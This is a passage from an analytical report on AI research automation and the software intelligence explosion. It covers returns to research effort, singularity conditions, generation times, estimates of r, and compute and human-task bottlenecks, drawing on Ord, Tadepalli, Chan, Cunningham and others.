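This ratio r is the returns to research effort. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* describes it as the number of times software doubles whenever the cumulative work on it doubles. If r is 2, a doubling of effort makes software four times as efficient, which provides more than enough AI labour for the next doubling of effort. If r is 0.5, the same doubling makes software only 1.4 times as efficient, which provides too little AI labour for the next one, so the loop fades.

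This condition doesn't depend on the amount of hardware. If λ is 0.5, a laboratory with a hundred times as many chips progresses ten times as fast from the same starting point, but its progress still fades if r is below 1.

### Three loops that start at the same speed

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates progress after AI has taken over AI research. According to the paper, if labour is the only input to research, each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table applies this rule to three loops whose first doubling takes six months.

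| λ − β | r | Length of successive doublings, in months | Time to a thousandfold improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | below 1 | 6, 8.5, 12, 17, 24 | about 37 years |
| 0 | exactly 1 | 6, 6, 6, 6, 6 | 5 years |
| +0.5 | above 1 | 6, 4.2, 3, 2.1, 1.5 | just under 20 months |

In the last row, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into about 20 months, at which point the model has a finite-time singularity.

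Eth and Davidson illustrate the same mechanism with AI systems that write research papers. At first the chips can run one system, which writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, those doublings take 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the next doubling takes only three papers, and the number keeps rising by half each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and a little over 1 month, and the series ends at 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but progress speeds up if each doubling of efficiency needs less than twice as many papers as the last, and fades if it needs more.

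A value of r below 1 doesn't rule out a period of very fast progress. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, Eth and Davidson calculate that the next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in under a year, even though progress slows throughout.

Conversely, an r above 1 can make little difference for years. If r is 1.2 and λ is 0.3, in line with Forethought's central guesses, each doubling takes only about 3 per cent less time than the last. With a first doubling of six months, a thousandfold improvement then takes 52 months, compared with 60 if progress did not accelerate, and the singularity is almost fifteen years away. Over the first year, this accelerating loop achieves about a fourfold improvement, far less than the fading one in the previous example. Forecasting the pace therefore requires the initial speed and λ as well as r.

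Exactly exponential growth looks like a coincidence in this model, because it requires λ to equal β. But Eth and Davidson suggest people might hold progress near that point. They could put up barriers when AI seemed to be advancing too fast and remove them when it seemed to be advancing too slowly, as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during the COVID pandemic.

### The exponents can change

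Cunningham and colleagues derive the same threshold by adding up the elasticities of two feedback loops. A loop's elasticity is the percentage by which it raises the rate of new improvements when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. In the first loop, past discoveries make new ones easier or harder, and the elasticity is Jones's 1 − β. In the second, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which finds further improvements. Progress accelerates by itself only if the two elasticities add up to more than 1.

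The strength of the second loop is the product of its links. Suppose that 1 per cent more efficiency makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that each 1 per cent gain in capability brings 0.5 per cent more improvements. The second loop then contributes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the first contributes 0.5, the total is 0.9. This is below 1, so progress fades even though AI helps a great deal.

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume that these elasticities are constant, and they think the loops may well weaken as some input runs short. Progress could therefore accelerate for a while and then stop accelerating. Forethought builds this into its simulation by assuming a ceiling on how good software can become. Each doubling lowers r by the same amount, until r reaches 0 at the ceiling. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the ceiling. Progress then slows,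 though it may still be much faster than before AI took over.

Burtsev (2026) independently derived a similar threshold in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, using the mathematics of stability. His reproduction number is the boost that a small gain in AI gives to later research, counting only what survives the development process, divided by the rate at which research gets harder. Above 1, small gains grow from one development cycle to the next, and below 1 they die away, just as an epidemic spreads if each case causes more than one further case. In this model too, the number eventually falls back below 1 as research nears a limit on what it can achieve.

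Burtsev also warns against inferring the number from the pace of progress. A developer with a lot of compute and many researchers can advance quickly while the number is below 1, and another can pass 1 without any visible change because the extra growth is tiny at first.

### Ord's test for a singularity

In Jones's equation with AI labour, any growth faster than exponential leads to a singularity. Ord shows that this results from writing the equation with a power of A. Many other functions are possible, and some grow faster than exponentially without reaching a singularity.

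Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the whole exponent 1 + λ − β. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the ratio λ/β is 2, but Ord's r is 1.25. Both equal 1 when λ equals β, so a reader who confuses them will still know whether progress speeds up but will misjudge how far it is from the threshold.

Ord starts from the general equation dA/dt = f(A), in which f can be any function that stays positive. A small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. Adding up these times from the starting level to infinity gives the date of the singularity:

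t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

Suppose A grows at rate f(A). The time it takes to grow past every finite value is the integral of 1/f(A) from its starting level to infinity. If the integral is finite, A reaches a singularity after that much time. If it is infinite, A may still grow extremely fast, but it stays finite at every date. For example, if f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the integral is 1, so the singularity comes after one unit of time, and A reaches 10 after 0.9 units. If f(A) = A, which is ordinary exponential growth, every tenfold increase takes the same time, so the integral is infinite.

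The function f(A) = A log A lies between these two cases. Its growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually overtakes every exponential. But the integral is still infinite, so A, which grows as a double exponential, remains finite at every date. Squaring the logarithm, which gives f(A) = A (log A)², is enough to produce a singularity.

Ord suggests that A log A might arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each one becomes slightly more productive as the others share their results, so that each contributes in proportion to log A. He admits that such growth occupies a narrow range, and that it could easily be pushed out of that range if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate work. If this were his only argument, he writes, the possibility would be little more than an interesting footnote.

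### Generation time

Ord's stronger argument concerns time. In all the equations so far, an improvement feeds back into research the instant it occurs. In reality, a developer first has to turn the improvement into a working system, which can take months if it involves a long training run. Ord calls the time needed for one trip around the loop the "generation time".

A singularity is impossible if the generation time is fixed, because only finitely many generations fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. To see how much difference this makes, suppose that in the accelerating loop from the table above, where λ − β is +0.5, the pace of research changes only when a new model takes over, every six months.

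| Months | A with instant feedback | A with a new model every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 12 | 5.8 | 2.8 |
| 18 | 68 | 5.4 |
| 24 | no finite value | 13 |
| 36 | no finite value | 187 |
| 48 | no finite value | about 42,000 |

Progress still accelerates in the right-hand column, where the first model improves on its predecessor by a factor of 1.6 and the eighth by a factor of 25. But with the delay, it takes four years to reach a 42,000-fold improvement, whereas without the delay the explosion ends within two years.

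A singularity therefore requires the generation time to approach zero quickly enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period. Solomonoff's generation times of 24, 12, 6 and 3 months shrink fast enough. If the nth generation instead takes 24/n months, giving 24, 12, 8, 6, 4.8 and so on, the times still approach zero, but too slowly, because their sum grows without limit.

Ord proves that the only other necessary condition is that the gains add up without limit, even if they shrink from one generation to the next. He compares two loops to show how much more the generation time matters than the size of the gains. In the first, the generation time falls as 1/n, and there is no singularity even though each generation multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. In the second, the generation time falls slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and there is a singularity even though the nth generation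 adds only 1/n to A.

Generation time is easily confused with doubling time. Suppose a developer releases a new model every six months, and successive models improve on their predecessors by factors of 2, 4 and 16. The average doubling time falls from 6 months to 3 and then to 1.5. If the pattern continued, the doubling time would approach zero, but each generation would still take six months, so there would be no singularity.

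Burtsev finds a similar limit. A small gain can multiply by at most the reproduction number in each development cycle, however much research a developer does. If the number is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year. Only a shorter cycle or a higher reproduction number can raise that limit.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can already redesign its scaffold, the software that feeds it instructions and tools, within seconds. But this changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same. Better methods for the main training run take months to yield results, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology could take decades.

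He therefore considers a different course plausible. In it, progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over, the generation time falls and growth becomes faster than exponential. Once the generation time stops falling, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, and it levels off as the software approaches whatever limit applies. This course has no singularity, but it could still be an intelligence explosion, since even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

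### More workers or cleverer ones

If A is the efficiency of software, doubling A lets the same chips run twice as many AI workers of the same ability. After ten doublings, a laboratory can run 1,024 times as many workers, but they need not be more intelligent. Ord therefore says that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion" and that nobody who uses them has yet modelled a literal intelligence explosion.

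Modellers try to account for smarter AI by treating it as extra workers. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in ability as one doubling of software if it raises AI's total intellectual output as much as a doubling of efficiency would. Forethought does the same. This method keeps the equation simple, but it assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, rejects the assumption that enough weaker AI researchers can match a stronger one. He points out that under the standard model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. By the same reasoning, a million copies of a mediocre model may be unable to do what one excellent model can.

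His own model divides research into many tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much AI gets done on those tasks per unit of compute, so a gain in efficiency acts like adding AI workers. The model holds the numbers of human researchers and chips fixed. The tasks are complements, so a laboratory can't fully make up for too little of one by doing more of another.

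Suppose first that efficiency improves quickly but capability doesn't. AI labour becomes abundant on some tasks, and the tasks that only humans can do hold everything else back. Tadepalli gives the most research that a laboratory could do with unlimited AI labour as

L / h^(1/(1−σ)),

where L is the number of human researchers, h is the share of tasks that only humans can do, and σ (sigma), a number between 0 and 1, measures how easily tasks substitute for each other. If σ is 0.5 and humans are needed for half of the tasks, even unlimited AI labour can raise output to only four times what the humans would achieve alone. If their share falls to a quarter, the limit rises to sixteen times.

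Now suppose capability improves but efficiency doesn't. AI can do more of the tasks, but the same chips have to be divided among them. If the chips provide as much labour as 100 researchers and the laboratory employs 100 people, total output can never exceed that of 200 researchers, however many tasks AI learns to do.

An explosion therefore needs both kinds of progress. Let a 1 per cent rise in the level of AI technology increase efficiency by η (eta) per cent and reduce the human-only share of tasks by μ (mu) per cent. Tadepalli's two conditions are

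λη > β and λμ > (1 − σ)β.

If η is 1, the first condition is the familiar requirement that λ exceed β. The second is new, and it becomes easier to meet as σ approaches 1. Dividing the left side of each condition by the right gives two versions of r, and the smaller one determines the long-run outcome. Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with inputs from ranges that span the published evidence, and both ratios were above 1 in 49 per cent of them. He warns that this share is not the probability of an explosion. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the simulations, so he considers it the more likely obstacle.

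In this model, the share of research done by humans shrinks towards zero without reaching it. If that share shrinks fast enough, an explosion can still happen without the full automation that Eth and Davidson start from.

Ord regards the labour explosion as something of a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, and presumably would if that brought faster progress. This fits Tadepalli's argument if the AI workers can already do every research task as well as people. If they can't, the standard model can be too optimistic, because it allows more copies to make up for missing abilities. Tadepalli only partly fixes this problem, because he still treats doing a single task better and doing it more cheaply as the same thing, though he considers this more acceptable for one task than for research as a whole. He also leaves out the compute needed for experiments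 and for training new models.

### What a model's infinity means

A model with a singularity must fail before the date it predicts, but that date can still indicate roughly when the explosion will end. In the accelerating loop with instant feedback, A reaches a thousand times its starting value after 19.8 months and a million times after 20.5. If software hits a limit somewhere in that range, the limit's exact position changes when the explosion ends by less than a month, but it changes how good the software is at the end by up to a factor of a thousand. With a new model every six months, the date is much less informative, because the same growth takes years longer.

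The meaning of an infinite value also depends on what A measures, because some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time between a system's mistakes. A system that gets 99 per cent of its tasks right makes a mistake every hundred tasks on average, and one that gets 99.9 per cent right makes one every thousand. At 100 per cent, the average becomes infinite, although the system has only become perfectly reliable at that kind of task.

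He thinks the time horizon published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has the same weakness. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. A model with an infinite time horizon would reliably do tasks of any length, provided they were the kinds in METR's collection. It might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning, and another system might be far better. Similarly, infinite efficiency would mean unlimited AI labour, but not necessarily good judgement in fields where nobody can check the answers automatically.

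A change of scale can turn exponential growth into linear growth, as with Elo points in chess, but it doesn't remove a singularity if the new scale has no upper limit. If A grows past every finite value by a certain date, so does its logarithm.

Observers also can't identify a singularity from a stretch of data alone. Ord imagines a measure of AI that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential for ever but never reach a singularity. The integral test depends on how f behaves all the way to infinity, which no finite record can show. An r above 1 over some range is therefore evidence for an explosion, and an r below 1 is evidence against it, but in Ord's view neither is conclusive without strong assumptions about the form of the equation. He recommends also watching how r changes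 over time and how far developers can shorten the generation time, and he suggests that governments might require them to report it.

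## How much AI progress research effort buys

Researchers estimate r from the historical record of how much research went in and how much progress came out. The simplest method needs only two growth rates. In Jones's equation, technology grows at the rate L^λ / A^β. If this rate has stayed roughly constant while the number of researchers rose, the top and bottom of the fraction must have grown equally fast. So λ times the growth rate of L equals β times the growth rate of A, which gives

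r = λ/β = growth rate of A / growth rate of L.

For example, if a type of software becomes four times as efficient (two doublings) while the number of people working on it grows eightfold (three doublings), r is two-thirds.

This shortcut gives only the ratio. To forecast the speed of progress, researchers also need λ and β separately, so they have to fit the whole equation to year-by-year data. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho survey the statistical methods for doing this in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024).

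### Ideas get harder to find

The best-known measurements come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, including Jones. They compared research effort with progress in several industries and found that each researcher contributed less and less to growth. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as it did in the early 1970s.

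For chips, r is high, at roughly 5. Research effort grew 18-fold over four decades, which is a little over four doublings, and the number of transistors doubled about 20 times in the same period. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find while each doubling of effort still produces several doublings of technology.

This figure doesn't carry over directly to AI. As Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues measured research by spending, which covers equipment as well as people. A software feedback loop with a fixed stock of chips can add only labour, so the relevant r is lower.

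Cunningham and colleagues cite Eth and Davidson, as well as Erdil and colleagues, for the finding that software progress would not keep accelerating with a fixed number of researchers. Eth and Davidson also conclude that automated AI research could overcome diminishing returns. These findings are compatible because once AI does the research, improving the software also expands the research workforce.

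*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives the most direct estimates for AI. Its central estimates of r, based on historical data from three subfields of AI research, are between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues report the 90 per cent credible intervals (ranges with a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right) as 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21. Two of the three include values at which progress would fade, and the third only just excludes them.

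### Tenfold faster in 17 months

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out how quickly progress could accelerate if AI did all the research. They average the central values for the three subfields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. The growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β), and λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31.
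2. Each doubling then takes 1/1.31, or about 76 per cent, as long as the one before.
3. For the growth rate to rise tenfold, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 times, or about 8.5 times. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine.
4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, because better software currently doubles training efficiency about that often.
5. The nine doublings together take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) months, which is about 17 months.

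The last doubling takes only about 15 days, and the equation reaches its singularity less than two months later.

If r is slightly below 1, however, each doubling takes longer than the one before. With λ still at 1.40, an r of 0.9 gives a β of 1.56, and each doubling takes 11 per cent longer. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which r is exactly 1.

| r | Successive doublings, in months | Time to a 512-fold improvement | Pace by then |
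|---|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0, 1.5 | 17 months | 11 times the initial pace |
| 1 | 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5, 4.5 | 40.5 months | unchanged |
| 0.9 | 4.5, 5.0, 5.6, 6.2, 6.9 | 65 months | 38 per cent of the initial pace |

If r is 0.9, the pace of progress never rises. Software still becomes about ten times as efficient in the first 17 months, but it would have become 14 times as efficient if the initial pace had continued.

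Ho and Whitfill's intervals are much wider. With λ at 1.40 and r at 3.2, progress becomes ten times faster in under nine months. If r is 0.38, the second doubling alone takes about 22 months. The 17-month figure comes from the middle of a range that includes both a sudden explosion and a near standstill.

The result also depends on λ. If r stays at 1.39 but λ is 0.5, a tenfold speed-up takes 24 doublings and about 44 months. Software would by then be almost 17 million times as efficient as at the start, and its efficiency may well hit a limit before that.

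The calculation is cautious in starting from today's pace, because full automation would enormously enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) a day. On a benchmark of AI research, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by the tokens per run gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten either way.

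But the equation deserves little trust for a workforce that large. If λ stayed at 1.40, a workforce a thousand times as large would make progress about 16,000 times as fast, and the first doubling would take around 12 minutes. Chan and colleagues warn that economists have tested such models only on growth of a few per cent a year. Some problems have to be solved in sequence, and hardware speed is limited, however many researchers there are.

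### Reasons to distrust r

Most of the data comes from years when developers were greatly increasing their chips as well as their research staff, so the estimates of r are probably too high. Economists and AI researchers usually can't observe better algorithms directly, so they estimate how much of a model's improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to algorithms. For example, if a new model used four times as much compute as an old one but performs as well as the old one would have with twelve times as much, they conclude that algorithms became three times as efficient.

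This subtraction works only if the algorithmic gain would have been the same without the extra compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that it often would not. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, improves large training runs a lot but small ones fairly little. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as there is enough compute to exploit them. In that case, AI would soon stop improving once the stock of chips stopped growing, however many good algorithms researchers discovered.

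They also give a reason why the bias may be smaller than it looks. Researchers may have concentrated on methods that suit huge training runs because they expected huge training runs. With a fixed stock of chips, they might look for methods that suit small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent. The historical record can't settle this, because the leading developers have never had to work with a fixed stock of chips for long.

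The λ value of 1.40 is itself suspicious, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Researchers in these fields may help each other that much, but λ would also come out this high if the number of chips grew along with the number of researchers and the estimate attributed the effects of both to the researchers.

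Counting the researchers is also difficult. Ho and Whitfill used the number of different authors who published papers in a subfield. This can bias r in either direction, depending on how fast the uncounted workforce grew. Suppose efficiency triples while the number of authors doubles, which gives an r of about 1.6. If progress also relied on people in neighbouring fields, and the total workforce tripled, r is only 1. If the total grew by half, r is 2.7. Including a neighbouring field that contributed nothing causes the same kind of error.

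Another problem is that existing estimates of r use training efficiency to measure A. The feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can run, which depends on how efficiently finished models run. More efficient training produces a more capable model from the same chips, but not necessarily more copies. To bridge this gap, Chan and colleagues assume that doubling training efficiency is worth doubling the number of researchers, an assumption they call "potentially questionable".

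Nobody knows which way this substitution biases the result. If a brilliant researcher can do work that mediocre researchers can't do in any number, gains in ability are worth more than the assumption allows, and the true r is higher. Research on running models more efficiently could have higher or lower returns than research on training them. The price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the task, but part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware.

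Other omissions make estimates of r too low. Most estimates cover only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leave out gains from later training and from the software that lets a model use tools. They are also based on the work of human researchers, so they assume that AI effort produces as much progress as the same amount of human effort.

That assumption looks too generous for current systems. Cunningham and colleagues describe a test by METR in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors' labour costs about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress largely stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. If AI research kept following this pattern, estimates of r based on human research would be too high. But much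 of this weakness would presumably be gone by the time AI could do all research as well as people.

### A threshold of 15 per cent

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that, for the acceleration in AI progress to sustain itself, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. The ECI is a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Developers could estimate this threshold before AI does all the research.

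The figure comes from tracing one improvement through the feedback loop. In Epoch AI's data, the ECI rises by about 4.5 points when training compute doubles. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect, because either change doubles what a developer can get out of a training run. To estimate how much extra research the next doubling of efficiency takes, they compare the growth of efficiency with the growth of research effort. By one estimate, algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Staff numbers at leading developers have grown two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort also triples each year. Because the two growth rates are equal, the return to research is 1, which means that each doubling of efficiency takes a doubling of effort.

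A gain of 4.5 points must therefore double research effort to keep the loop going at a constant pace. In the paper's calculation, each point must add about 15 per cent to research effort. This is 1/6.5, where 6.5 is the number of points gained when compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). If the gains compound, the figure is nearer 17 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would pass the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

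The return of 1 in this calculation is not directly comparable with Ho and Whitfill's r of 1.2 to 1.9, because the calculation counts both people and compute as research effort, whereas their r counts only people. If labour is only part of what produces progress, doubling labour alone produces less progress than doubling all the inputs.

### How close is AI to the threshold?

To estimate the actual gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding tool, Claude Code. At that time there was no conclusive evidence that AI made software engineers more productive, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In a survey Anthropic published with another model, Claude Mythos Preview, its engineers reported that Claude made them four times as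 productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is a compound gain of roughly 9 per cent per point.

That is below the threshold, and the true figure for this period is probably even lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. It also applies only to the engineers' own tasks, and research as a whole gains less because it depends on compute as well as labour. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, these gains would be 2 to 4 per cent per point.

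However, the 9 per cent is an average, and the gain per point appears to be rising. Cunningham and colleagues note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each of those eight would have added roughly 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The latest models could therefore already exceed it, even though the average over almost a year and a half is lower.

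The threshold is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress differ widely. The table shows the same calculation with the other estimates Cunningham and colleagues list, again assuming that research effort triples each year.

| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | Return to research | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
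| 2.5-fold (pre-training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (pre-training, the figure they use) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of training) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

A gain of 9 per cent a point would already be enough under the highest estimate, but less than a quarter of what is needed under the lowest. Tadepalli reaches a similar conclusion with a separate model, in which the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. The growth rate of research effort is also changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is now more than tripling each year and efficiency is not keeping up, the return is lower and the threshold is higher.

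Cunningham and colleagues also suggest estimating the gain per point from what developers spend. Older data on the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer imply that one more ECI point is worth about 15 to 30 per cent more AI workers. How much this adds to research effort depends on the share of the research budget spent on running those workers. Developers don't publish this share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low. If it were a tenth, one more point would raise research effort by only 1.5 to 3 per cent. The loop would then have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself.

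Naam estimates the same shortfall in his sceptical essay. It is much larger than the gap between 9 and 15 per cent, but it could also close quickly, because AI's contribution rises with its share of the budget. The old trade-off data even offer some support for a strong loop after full automation. Doubling training efficiency adds 4.5 ECI points, which would be equivalent to having between two and almost four times as many AI workers. Chan and colleagues assume only twice as many.

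Developers could narrow most of these ranges with figures they already have. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast algorithmic efficiency grows in their laboratories, how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

### Garicano and Imas on the rising price of progress

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress costs more in research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely. The economist Noah Smith summarises their post in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*.

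Rising costs alone can't settle the matter, as the example of computer chips shows. Even with the r of 1.39 that Chan and colleagues use, each doubling of efficiency takes about 65 per cent more research effort than the one before, and the loop would stop speeding up only if it took at least twice as much. According to Smith, Garicano and Imas's work supports the claim that β is above 0, which Chan and colleagues also accept, but not the stronger claim that β is above λ. Their spending figures also include the cost of chips, so part of the increase may reflect larger training runs rather than scarcer ideas.

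## What could hold the feedback loop back

An r above 1 makes progress speed up only if labour is all that AI research needs. But researchers also need chips for experiments, data to train models on, and time for results to come in. AI labour could multiply a thousandfold while one of these stayed scarce, and the pace of progress would depend mostly on the scarce one.

### Compute for experiments

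Researchers usually have to test an idea to know whether it improves a model, and the tests use a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for final training runs. Automating the researchers would not add compute, and whether that slows progress depends on how well labour can replace compute.

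Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it can't. In AI research, labour could substitute for compute if more careful researchers could learn as much from fewer experiments. The two would be complements if every good idea eventually had to pass a large test. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other, and Tadepalli's model applies it to research tasks. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. At 0, extra labour is useless without extra compute.

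Suppose that labour and compute start out equally important, and AI multiplies the labour by a thousand while the stock of chips stays the same. Research effort rises about 330-fold if σ is 2.6, but slightly less than doubles if σ is 0.5.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became far cheaper over those years relative to researchers' pay. A firm that can easily swap one input for another buys much more of whichever gets cheaper, so its spending shifts towards that input. The developers' spending did shift towards compute, and the baseline estimate of σ is 2.58. At that value, when the relative price of compute halves, a developer uses about six times as much of it per researcher.

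Whitfill and Wu then repeated the estimate, replacing a developer's total research compute with the number of experiments it could run near the size of the latest model. They did this because larger models may need larger experiments. Training runs grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though compute got cheaper. By this measure, developers had shifted their spending towards the input that was becoming more expensive, as firms do when they can't easily replace it. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from 0. The same spending pattern therefore suggests that substitution is easy if total compute is the input that matters, but almost impossible if large experiments are.

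If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, the fixed stock of chips limits research effort, and progress can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI. More efficient algorithms don't remove the limit. They reduce the compute a given experiment needs, but they improve the main training run by the same proportion, so an experiment near the size of that run still takes as large a share of the chips.

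Neither estimate deserves much confidence, because each rests on only 27 annual observations, many of them partly guesswork. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if it did. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year imply that research compute was nine times training compute, though the two sources may not count the same things. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices another way.

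A common reply is that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. If a test at a thousandth of full size is informative enough, the same chips can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu allow for this, but point out that a fixed factor doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. It raises the limit on progress once, and AI labour then grows until it reaches the new limit. To keep the loop accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at prediction, learning from tests at a ten-thousandth of full size, then a hundred-thousandth, and so on.

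Chan and colleagues think this is possible, because researchers can already extrapolate from very small models, and more research could improve their methods. But some of the most valuable ideas may be hard to recognise at small scale. The transformer helps large training runs much more than small ones, so a small test would have understated its value.

### Tasks that stay at human speed

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and ten of those days are work that people must do. If AI does the rest ten times faster, the project takes 19 days. If AI does it a hundred times faster, the project takes about 11 days. Even if AI did it instantly, the project would still take ten days, so it can speed up at most tenfold.

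Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a fraction f of the work goes S times faster, the whole goes 1/(1 − f + f/S) times faster. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (Duraisamy, 2025) applies this to science and gives an example in which AI speeds up 40 per cent of the work 90-fold. The whole then goes only about 65 per cent faster.

Economists make a similar argument about weak links, the tasks that limit what a whole process can produce. Charles Jones, whose equation the models of self-improvement use, developed this argument for the whole economy with Philippe Aghion and Benjamin Jones. As machines make the results of some tasks abundant, the remaining tasks increasingly determine how much the economy can produce. The three economists therefore stressed that explosive growth depends on full automation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin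 Jones applies the same reasoning to research. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are.

The limit on the speed-up depends heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are. Amdahl's law assumes that a project needs its tasks in fixed proportions, so that doing more of one never makes up for doing less of another (σ = 0). Tadepalli instead uses a central value of 0.61, taken from an economic model by Epoch AI. With that value, his formula implies that a laboratory with unlimited AI labour could produce at most about 370 times the human research output if people were still needed for a tenth of the tasks. Needing people for that tenth could therefore cap the speed-up at ten times or at several hundred, and the published evidence on σ is too weak to show which is closer.

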